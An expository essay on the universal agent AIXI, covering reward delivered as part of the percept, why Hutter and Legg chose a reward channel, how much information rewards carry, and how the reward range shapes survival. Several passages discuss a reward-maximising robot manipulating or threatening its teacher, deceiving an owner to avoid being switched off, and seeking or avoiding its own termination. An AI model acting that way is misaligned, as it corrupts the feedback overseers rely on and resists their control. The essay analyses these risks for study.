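# Reward as part of what an agent perceives: the assumption in universal agents and its limits as a model of real feedback

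## How a universal agent receives its reward

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker with unlimited computing power, meant to do well in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build one, but the idea is useful for studying what an agent would do if it reasoned as well as possible from what it had seen, without the limits of hardware and engineering.

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first proposed in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two older theories: Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which favours simple explanations of the data, and sequential decision theory, which finds the best plan for an agent that already knows the probabilities. Researchers still use the model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026),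 places universal AI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through human-level systems.

The definition of AIXI assumes that an agent learns what it is supposed to achieve from a reward it perceives. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number usually between 0 and 1. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The mathematics works whether or not real designers can tell a machine what they want in this way.

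### The cycle of action and percept

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a two-player, turn-based game. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment returns a percept $e_t$, and step $t+1$ begins.

Hutter pictures the same arrangement as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes), one for the agent and one for the environment, connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape, so the agent receives information about the environment only through the percept tape.

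The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, after every history. An environment gives a probability for each possible percept after every history and action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, the agent can usually replace the history with a short description of its current situation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that in the general theory, no summary of the past simpler than the history itself is sufficient. Hutter had in mind an agent that lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles in a world with about $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so it is unlikely to meet the same situation twice.

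Each percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The two parts can differ greatly in size. Hutter suggested a video image for the observation and a single bit for the reward.

The range of the reward varies between presentations. Hutter's 2003 account allows any range from 0 up to some maximum, while *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) introduces rewards simply as real numbers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the range from 0 to 1, which is now a common convention. Any bounded scale can be rescaled to this range. For example, chess rewards of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win become 0, 0.5 and 1. The ranking of policies does not change, as long as the agent's actions cannot change the number of steps.

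A reward applies to one step, while the agent needs to compare whole courses of action. The value of a policy is the sum of future rewards that it can expect in a given environment. Hutter's basic version adds the rewards without weights up to a fixed final step $m$. Kim and Lee let the interaction run forever and give later rewards less weight:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

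The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1, like the rewards. The value is the average of $R_t$ over everything that might happen.

Hutter used chess to show why an agent must maximize value, its expected total future reward, rather than immediate reward. If the agent is rewarded only for winning, at the end of the game, immediate reward can't guide its opening moves. Hutter thought that even if captures were also rewarded, an agent that considered only the next capture would still play very badly.

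### AIXI's decision rule

An agent that knew its environment could work out the policy of highest value by calculation alone. AIXI does not know its environment, and its rule deals with that by averaging over every environment a program could describe. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line. Let $a_{1:m}$ stand for all the actions from the first step to the last, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the percepts. At step $k$ the agent then takes the action

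$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum represents the agent's beliefs. $U$ is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Given $q$ and a list of actions, $U$ prints a list of percepts. Each program is therefore a complete hypothesis about the environment, specifying what the agent will see and what reward it will get for anything it might do. The condition under the sum keeps only programs that print exactly the percepts in question. For past steps, these are the percepts the agent actually received, so a program that predicted a different image or reward at step 3 is permanently excluded.

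Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Simple environments therefore start out more probable than complicated ones, in line with Ockham's razor. Several programs may describe the same environment, and their weights then add up, with the shortest contributing most. Many authors therefore leave the programs out and give each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Perrier (2025) writes the classical rule this way in *Quantum AIXI* before adapting it to quantum mechanics.

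Adding up the weighted predictions of all these environments gives the universal mixture, written $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The left side is the weight the agent gives to the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if it takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

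The bracketed sum, $[r_k+\dots+r_m]$, is the total reward from the present step to the last. It excludes earlier rewards because no action can change them now, but they still affect the decision through the condition on the programs.

The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum gives the value of the best action in reply. The agent starts at the final step, finds the best last action for every history that could lead there, then moves back one step and repeats the calculation until it reaches the present. The order matters because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it. The $\arg\max$ at the front gives the action with the highest result. Kim and Lee summarize this by describing AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

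No computer can follow the rule exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Hutter describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Computers can run scaled-down approximations, and one of these learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Scrub or rest

The rule can be illustrated with a cleaning robot that acts for two steps and can scrub or rest at each one. Its camera shows the same grey picture whatever it does, so the observations carry no information. Only two environments are possible. Scrubbing gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, while resting gives 0.2 in both. The robot starts with a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B.

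Weights like these could come from program lengths. Suppose a toy machine runs just three programs, written 0, 10 and 11. If 0 and 10 both compute environment A and 11 computes environment B, A gets a weight of $\frac12+\frac14=0.75$ and B gets $\frac14=0.25$.

| First action | First reward | Probability | Best second action | Expected total over both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 1 | 0.75 | Scrub | 1 + 1 = 2 |
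| Scrub | 0 | 0.25 | Rest | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Rest | 0.2 | 1 | Scrub | 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95 |

Scrubbing first is worth $0.75\times2+0.25\times0.2=1.55$. Resting first is worth 0.95. The robot scrubs.

The robot maximises reward, so it chooses by comparing the numbers in the last column. It also uses the reward as evidence about which environment it is in. A first reward of 1 rules out B. A first reward of 0 rules out A, and the robot then stops scrubbing and rests for a reward of 0.2. A robot that ignored this evidence and scrubbed twice would expect a total reward of only 1.5.

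The gain here is only 0.05, and the robot would scrub first either way. With weights of 0.15 on A and 0.85 on B, the evidence changes the decision. A single scrub now has an expected reward of 0.15, less than the 0.2 for resting, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would rest. Over two steps, scrubbing first has an expected reward of $0.15\times2+0.85\times0.2=0.47$, against 0.4 for resting twice. The robot gives up some expected reward at the first step to find out whether scrubbing brings reward.

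The robot can find out which environment it is in only by scrubbing. Resting gives the same reward in both, so a robot that rests ends the step with the same weights it began with. Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions, including those about reward, converge on the truth for the actions it takes, but this result doesn't cover actions it never tries.

### Three claims inside one assumption

The assumption that an agent receives its reward as part of what it perceives contains at least two claims, and most people who apply the model to real machines add another without stating it.

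The number claim is that how well things are going at each step can be expressed as one number between 0 and 1. If the designers of the cleaning robot care about both a clean floor and an unbroken vase, they must decide how much clean floor a vase is worth, because the robot's formula takes only one number. A well-known version of this claim in reinforcement learning is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) quote it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some theorems give conditions under which preferences can be expressed as such a sum, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that these theorems typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant about the past, which need not be true in a universal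 agent's environment. For universal agents, the number claim is therefore closer to a modelling choice than to a proven result.

In the universal-agent model, the agent receives a numerical reward at each step as a marked part of its input, or percept, so it does not have to guess which part is the reward. Hutter writes the reward as a function of the percept $x_k$, $r_k = r(x_k)$, and the agent can read it off directly. AIXI has to learn when rewards come, but the goal of maximizing them is built in.

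Other universal agents depend just as heavily on receiving rewards in their percepts. Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, builds no model of its environment. It forecasts its future total reward directly, and it learns to do this from totals it computes from the rewards in its history. Without rewards in its percepts, AIQI would have nothing to forecast. But the cycle of action and percept does not require rewards. Wyeth and Hutter define a percept as an observation and "(possibly)" a reward, and they supply the agent's goal by other means.

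The accuracy claim is that the number received reflects what the designers want, whatever the agent does. AIXI's formal definition makes only the number claim and the delivery claim. It has no symbol for what the designers want, so it cannot represent a reward as wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward comes from a sensor that, in environment A, gives 1 whenever the brush spins, with or without water in the tank. Every figure in the table stays the same, and scrubbing first still has a value of 1.55. The calculation is correct about rewards, but it doesn't measure whether the floor gets clean.

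People who use the model to describe real feedback add the claim that the reward is accurate, usually through their choice of words. When Hutter restricts the reward to two values, he reads 1 as "good" or "correct" and 0 as "bad" or "error", though the equations require only that 1 be larger than 0. In his 2012 overview, he goes further and imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward combines its own "well-being", measured for instance by battery level and the condition of its body, with reward and punishment from a teacher. This reward can be accurate or inaccurate, because whether the robot did what the teacher wanted is a fact outside the formula.

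Hutter did not take that match for granted. He thought AIXI could learn from rather crude teachers as long as their rewards leaned in the right direction. In the same discussion, he expected that such a robot might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. A teacher whose rewards are roughly right while a robot cleans can get them badly wrong once it has learned to frighten people, so the hard part of the accuracy claim is that it must hold "whatever the agent does".

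## Why Hutter and Legg gave the agent a reward channel

An agent can act and receive percepts without rewards, so Hutter needed a reason to add them. In the first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he started from a practical difficulty. AI systems should be useful to people, but except in special cases nobody knows in advance what function a useful system should maximise or what environment it will work in. He wanted a theory that could handle both unknowns.

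Because the reward is part of the percept, AIXI learns what its designers want in the same way it learns about the rest of its environment. Its hypotheses about the environment cover rewards as well as images, so its uncertainty about what the designers want is part of its uncertainty about the environment.

Without the reward, the agent and the environment are symmetrical, since each just reads what the other writes. Hutter broke this symmetry on purpose, writing in 2003 that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward forces the agent to learn from the environment, but not the reverse. He added that this does not stop the agent from becoming the more intelligent of the two. People can choose to learn from the agent by treating part of its output as a reward of their own.

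### Three ways to give an agent a goal

A second argument for the reward channel came from an attempt to measure intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, and they chose the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. A test therefore has to give the agent a goal, and they considered three ways to do this.

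The designers can build the goal into the agent. This limits each agent to one goal, so a tester who wants to try the same agent on chess and then on driving would have to rebuild it in between.

One way to tell an agent its goal is to explain it in language. This works well for people, but Legg and Hutter thought it assumed too much about machines in general. They noted that direct explanation is not very effective even with a dog or a cat.

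Hutter and Legg chose to add a signal with the "simplest possible semantics", a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. They described this as a blend of the other two methods. The agent has one built-in goal, to collect as much reward as possible, and whoever decides when rewards arrive can use that goal to set it almost any task. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis he wrote under Hutter, gives the examples of playing chess, landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel.

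Legg and Hutter illustrated the arrangement with a small game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player then observes how the coins landed and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess or 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, 1 head comes up half the time, and 0 and 2 heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess 1. The tester never has to state the goal, because the environment's reward rule already defines it.

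In a test like this the reward cannot be wrong, because the tester's rule defines success. But the owner of a household robot wants a clean floor whether or not any rule rewards the robot for one, so the reward may not match what the owner wants. The argument from testing therefore supports using a reward where it is accurate by definition, but gives no reason to expect it to be accurate anywhere else.

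### The comparison with animals

Hutter and Legg modeled the reward channel on animal training. A tester can't tell a rat what a maze is for, so they put food at the end. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is fixed, perhaps to get more treats, but in a broader sense the goal is whatever trick the trainer chooses to reward.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged a drawback of teaching an agent its task through rewards. The agent has to find out what the task is and solve it at the same time, and its score reflects how well it does both. In the coin game, a player who knows the rules guesses 1 from the start and expects 4.5 correct guesses in nine rounds. A player who doesn't know them and tries each of the three guesses three times expects only 3, though this player may be just as clever. A tester can allow for this when interpreting the scores, but an owner training a real robot still has to deal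 with the mistakes it makes while learning.

An agent may also get no chance to learn from a wrong guess. Hutter gave the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops and receives zero reward from then on. By the time the reward falls, it is too late for the robot to respond. He concluded that an autonomous robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, at least enough to survive. Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and, in many species, a protected childhood. A trainer who uses treats relies on all of these, so the comparison with animals supports a mixture of reward and built-in goals more than reward alone.

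Trained animals also learn to influence their trainers. A dog that whines at the table until someone feeds it has learned to get rewards in a way its owner did not intend. Hutter feared that a robot might do the same on a larger scale, by manipulating or threatening its teacher. He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us.

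That seems right about ability, but it leaves out motive. An agent whose only goal is a number that a teacher types has a reason to manipulate the teacher in every task. A robot with a built-in goal of clean floors would have a reason to deceive its owner only when that helped it get floors clean, for instance if the owner was about to switch it off. Both could do harm, but the agent with a reward channel can reach its goal directly by influencing the teacher's state of mind. This also undermines Hutter's original reason for the channel, because people who can be frightened or flattered into giving a reward are no longer dictating what is good.

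### What the channel asks of designers

Even if nobody manipulates them, the people who send the reward still have to judge what the agent does, express each judgement as one number, keep sending the numbers, and tell the agent which part of its input is the reward.

The reward channel's main advantage is that designers only have to recognise what they want, not define it. Among the problems his theory covered, Hutter listed the production of "nice paintings", with a human as the judge. Almost anyone can give a painting a mark without being able to write down a function that measures how nice it is. The mark can also come late. An agent writing a novel could receive 0 for every sentence and a single 1 when a jury announces its prize. The theory would handle this without any change, though the agent would learn very slowly. Judging becomes hard when the judge can't tell by looking whether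 the work is good. Someone who can't read code can mark a program by whether it seems to run, but a program can seem to run without doing what they wanted.

Because reward is a single number, designers have to compare outcomes they may never have compared before. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 when it feels cold, 1 when it feels warm and 0.3 when it feels hot. An agent that stays hot for four steps collects 1.2, so it does better than one that is warm for one step and cold for three, which collects 1. The designers may well agree with that ranking, but their choice of numbers also ranks every other such combination, and they probably haven't thought about most of them. A suitable set of numbers may not always exist.

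A human teacher would have to give the agent a reward on every cycle. At one cycle a second, the $2^{32}$ cycles of Hutter's agent would take about 136 years. The formula also has no way to represent a missing judgement. Every percept contains a reward, so a teacher who is away is in effect sending some number, most naturally 0, which on Hutter's reading means "bad". An agent might work out from its observations that the teacher's absence explains the zeros, but it would have to learn this in addition to the task.

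A program or a sensor could send the rewards instead of a person. Legg and Hutter proposed this for intelligence tests, because a human who responds to every attempt is expensive and may be biased. The program is easy to write for the coin game. For a goal like being useful to people, however, it would have to recognise usefulness, and the reward channel was attractive because nobody knew how to specify that. Designers can automate rewards for goals they could have specified anyway, but for other goals they must either judge the agent's behaviour themselves or accept a program that measures something easier.

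### Which bits are the reward

Marking the reward is the easiest of these jobs, and a working program shows how to do it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents MC-AIXI-CTW, a scaled-down AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. It plans with Monte Carlo search, which tries out randomly sampled futures, and predicts with Context Tree Weighting, which replaces AIXI's uncomputable mixture over all programs.

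In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) describe a program that turns each percept into a fixed-length string of bits and joins all the percepts and actions into one long string. A cleaning robot might use three bits for the observation (dirt ahead, wall ahead, battery low) and a fourth for the reward. The percept 1001 would then mean dirt ahead, no wall, enough battery, and a reward of 1.

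The predictor works through the percept one bit at a time. For each bit it looks at the bits that came just before, and counts what followed the same pattern in the past. If it has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones there, it gives the next bit the following probability of being a 1:

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

After one zero and three ones, this comes to $3.5/5 = 0.7$. The predictor makes such an estimate for each of many ways of choosing how far back to look, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the simpler ways. It adds the agent's own actions to the string without predicting them. It predicts the reward bit in the same way as the bit for a wall.

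The reward gets its special role in the planner. To assess an action, the planner gets a likely next percept from the predictor, separates it into observation and reward, adds the reward to a running total, and continues to its planning horizon. It runs as many of these simulations as time allows and favors the actions with the highest average totals. The programmers must also give it the smallest and largest possible rewards, which it uses to put the totals on a standard scale when choosing which action to explore next.

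Suppose a programmer mistakenly told the planner that the reward was the first bit of the percept, which indicates dirt in front of the robot, instead of the fourth. The robot could have the same experiences and would learn from them in the same way, but it would try to have dirt in front of it as often as possible. A bit is the reward because the planner is instructed to add it up. That instruction takes only a line or two of code, because the programmers control the format of the input, and it doesn't affect whether the reward is accurate.

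### How much a reward can tell an agent

A single reward bit can't carry much information. Suppose a flat contains twenty objects, and the owner wants the robot to dust some of them and leave the others alone. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible lists of what to dust, so the robot starts with slightly more than a million candidate goals. If each reward is 0 or 1, then $n$ rewards can form $2^n$ different sequences. To single out any one of $N$ goals, the owner needs at least as many sequences as goals:

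$$2^n \ge N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \log_2 N$$

For a million goals, $\log_2 N$ is about 19.9, and the owner needs at least 20 rewards. Nineteen would give only 524,288 sequences.

The robot can reach this minimum by dusting one object at each step, if the owner gives a 1 for each object on the list and a 0 for each of the rest. Every reward then cuts the number of remaining lists in half. This is about as well as things can go, and it depends on both rewards being equally likely. A reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ carries on average

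$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.08 bits when $p$ is one in a hundred. At that rate, twenty bits take about 250 rewards. Hutter gave trainers advice that fits the formula: start with simple tasks, and give a positive reward to roughly the better half of the agent's outputs.

The agent can need far more than twenty rewards to identify its goal. Suppose the million candidate goals are the possible combinations of a safe, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. Each failed attempt rules out one candidate, so the agent needs half a million attempts on average. The minimum is still twenty rewards, since there are about as many goals as in the dusting example, but no action divides the candidates evenly.

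The calculation treats all the candidates as equally likely, but AIXI gives more weight from the start to those with shorter descriptions. "Dust everything" has a shorter description than most lists of twenty objects, so AIXI would need less evidence for it. Hutter estimated that an agent learning a relation $R$ from rewards alone needs at least about as many cycles as the relation's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(R)$, and in many cases far more. Goals full of exceptions therefore take more cycles to teach than simple ones.

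A finer scale would help, because with 256 levels each reward could carry eight bits, and three rewards would be enough to pick out one goal in a million. But the owner would need to use the levels consistently as a code, and someone rating dusting on that scale is unlikely to mean much by the difference between 143 and 144.

No scale helps with situations that never come up. If three of the twenty objects are in a locked cupboard, the robot can collect perfect rewards for the other seventeen and still have eight lists that agree with everything that has happened so far. The owner may have strong views about the porcelain in the cupboard, but the rewards can't convey them until the robot has a chance to dust it. The owner can solve this by opening the cupboard, but to teach the robot whether to break down a door when it smells smoke, designers would have to stage the emergency or wait for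 a real one.

Observations can carry much more information than rewards. Hutter thought an agent that received a reward only for winning at chess would probably learn too slowly to be practical, and suggested showing it sensible games instead, as pairs of positions and moves. He argued that AIXI would learn the pattern in such examples from the observations alone, at much more than one bit per cycle. It would then need rewards only to learn to use the pattern in its own moves, and the information this takes does not grow with the complexity of the pattern. Similarly, the owner of the flat could show the robot a written list. Twenty bits fit easily into one camera image, and a handful of rewards might be enough for the robot to learn that following lists leads to reward.

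### Does the objection to language still hold?

A written list is already a simple form of instruction. In 2007, Legg and Hutter could reasonably say that the ability to understand instructions was too much to assume of a machine. That objection is out of date for the most capable machines, since people now tell language models what to do in ordinary sentences and the models carry out long tasks on that basis. It still holds for machines in general, which is what Legg and Hutter needed, because their measure had to rank very simple learning programs on the same scale as everything else. Someone who only wants to instruct a capable machine doesn't need simpler programs to understand the instructions too.

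Instructions also have the advantage that they can arrive before the first mistake. "Recharge when the battery falls to a tenth" would save Hutter's robot, whereas any reward would come too late. Similarly, "Leave the porcelain alone" can be given before the cupboard is unlocked.

There is still a case for keeping a reward, because something has to connect understanding an instruction with acting on it. AIXI receives an instruction as part of an observation, a pattern of letters that may help it predict what comes next. It follows the instruction only if it expects doing so to bring reward. In today's language models, training makes the connection, partly through rewards.

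Instructions also leave out preferences that people cannot put into words beforehand but can express by judging results. Someone who asks for a nice painting may be unable to describe it further, yet can still choose between two finished ones. The theory also needs a quantity to maximise. Rewards provide one, so the values of two policies can be compared by arithmetic. With an instruction such as "keep the flat tidy", somebody would first have to decide how an untidy Monday compares with a broken lamp on Tuesday.

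These are good reasons to use a numerical reward, but they don't require the agent to perceive it at every step. Designers can use rewards during training to connect instructions to actions, then stop giving them. People can judge finished paintings without the painter seeing the scores. The arithmetic also works equally well if the agent calculates the reward itself, using a rule its designers gave it. Legg and Hutter needed a live signal because they wanted to set new tasks for an agent they couldn't rebuild or talk to. The case for delivering the reward through the agent's input is much weaker for a machine that can read, since people can give it new tasks in writing.

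## What the limits 0 and 1 do to the agent's goal

Whether an agent perceives its reward or calculates it from a rule, the theory of universal agents needs the reward to be a number, usually between 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, the theory often gives no answer, and the position of 0 can determine whether an agent tries to survive.

### Why reward has an upper limit

If an agent runs forever, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 0.5 both have an infinite total reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Discounting solves this problem as long as rewards are bounded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an agent that gets at most 1 per step can collect at most 10. If the reward could double at every step, the weighted rewards would be 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, and their total would be infinite.

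Universal agents also average over environments, and so does the test of intelligence that Legg and Hutter built on the reward channel. They score a policy $\pi$ by its value in every computable environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the policy can expect in environment $\mu$, and the weights are the ones AIXI uses. Legg and Hutter used no discount factor and allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Since the weights also add up to at most 1, every policy gets a score between 0 and 1.

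The common limit also stops an environment from counting for more just because its rewards are larger. Suppose a test has only two environments, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A collects 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other, while agent B collects 0.4 in each. A scores about 0.11 and B about 0.06. If the tester counts rewards in the second environment out of 100 instead of 1, A scores about 0.73 and B about 1.3. B now looks more intelligent, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

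### De Blanc's theorem

Rewards need a fixed limit. AIXI gives complicated environments very little weight, but De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that their low probability would not cancel out any enormous rewards they offered.

His agent assigns a real-valued utility to each infinite sequence of percepts. He makes two main assumptions. First, the agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a lower bound on each probability from the environment's description. Second, for some sequences, a program can calculate a minimum utility from the start of the sequence alone, and these minimums have no upper limit, so utility is unbounded above. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is always undefined.

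The proof constructs environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs, in a fixed ordering of all programs, prints before halting. For each $n$, de Blanc builds an environment that runs the program that prints $B(n)$, searches for a sequence of percepts with a guaranteed utility of at least $B(n)$, and sends that sequence to the agent whatever the agent does. The agent must give this environment a probability of at least $1/f(n)$, where $f$ is some computable function.

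No program can compute $B$, and $B(n)$ exceeds any computable function for infinitely many $n$. For infinitely many of these environments, therefore, utility times probability is at least

$$B(n)\times\frac{1}{f(n)} \ge 1$$

A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more has no finite total. Experience doesn't help the agent, because de Blanc can build each environment to agree with everything the agent has seen so far.

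Making utility grow slowly doesn't help either. A trading program whose utility was the logarithm of the logarithm of its profits would have the same problem, because even the double logarithm of $B$ grows faster than the probabilities shrink. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) showed, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. Discounting can't replace the limit, since a large enough reward outweighs any fixed discount.

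De Blanc suggested several ways to avoid this problem. Designers could restrict the agent to a smaller set of possible environments, but then it would no longer be universal. They could choose a utility function that no program can compute, and he gave an example that is unbounded but still has finite expectations. They could also make utility depend on something other than percepts. The theorem would then not apply, but the expectations might still not be finite. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution. Any agent that receives its reward as a fixed number of bits already has a bounded utility function.

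A bounded reward scale can't represent some goals. Suppose the designers of a rescue robot think that every life saved matters equally, however many the robot has saved already. Any bounded scale must eventually give less weight to additional lives. If saving $n$ people is worth $n/(n+1000)$, the first thousand lives add 0.5 in total, while the second million add only about 0.0005. The designers can move the point where the scale flattens, but they can't remove it. This is acceptable if they know roughly how many people the robot could ever save. But a universal agent has to consider environments of every size, so the scale will be badly wrong for some of them.

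### Why it matters where 0 lies

If an interaction never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes every value by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the interaction can end, and the agent counts everything after the end as 0, the agent collects the constant only until then. A positive constant therefore favours policies that make the interaction last longer, and a negative one favours policies that end it sooner.

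In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2. Each risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Halving the rewards to 1/2 and 1 fits them into the usual range. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 at every step, so its value is 1/2. An agent that always takes the risk gets its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on:

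$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots = \tfrac13$$

The safe policy is better. Subtracting a constant from both rewards leaves the gap between them at 1/2, but it can reverse the result:

| Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of always safe | Value of always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
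| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent loses by continuing, so an early end is good for it. The third row is more awkward for designers because the agent prefers the risk even though both rewards are between 0 and 1, which shows that keeping to the standard range does not make an agent careful. A designer who gives 0.1 for ordinary safe work, to leave room on the scale for something exceptional, also gives the agent little reason to survive.

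Designers can avoid this by deciding explicitly what an ending is worth. If the agent counts an ending as 0.25 per step from then on, instead of 0, the first row of the table becomes a tie. Designers have to choose this number, for example by asking how bad a robot's breakdown would be compared with a day of ordinary work.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI has to deal with endings even if its designers never think about them. Some of the programs in its mixture print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude them, because no algorithm can identify all such programs. As a result, its predictions can add up to less than 1. It might give probability 0.6 to a picture of a clean floor and 0.3 to a picture of a dirty one, with 0.1 left over. Such a set of predictions is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss:

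$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and the sum covers every percept $e$ that might come next.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that an agent that maximises value behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. This holds without anyone writing the 0 into the agent, because the missing percepts add nothing to the sum of rewards.

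The choice of reward range therefore determines whether the agent avoids death or chooses it. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, it will not take an action that means certain death. If all its rewards are negative, it will take an action that means certain death whenever one is available. The first result covers only certain death, so it doesn't conflict with the perilous environment, where an agent with positive rewards may accept a 1/2 chance of dying.

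AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying from what it has survived. Suppose an agent in the perilous environment starts with a weight of 0.9 on the true hypothesis, that the risky action ends the interaction half the time, and 0.1 on the hypothesis that it never does. After taking the risk five times and surviving, it gives the safe hypothesis a weight of about 0.78. It now estimates the chance of dying on the next try at 11%, when the chance is still 50%, and only its death could correct the mistake. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying falls towards 0 if it keeps surviving, however dangerous its environment is. This applies only to the actions it takes, so an agent that never goes near a cliff can continue to believe that jumping would kill it.

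Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safeguard. Negative rewards would give an agent a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, so designers would not have to specify a condition for shutting it down. The researchers acknowledged that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The safeguard would also have to take effect when the agent became dangerous, without waiting for it to finish its work, but negative rewards don't distinguish between these two points, and the agent would stop at the first opportunity.

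Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops printing may have nothing more to predict, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when an agent is about to die. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. In their main version, the agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses don't predict, so where a prediction is missing, it expects the lowest possible reward from then on.

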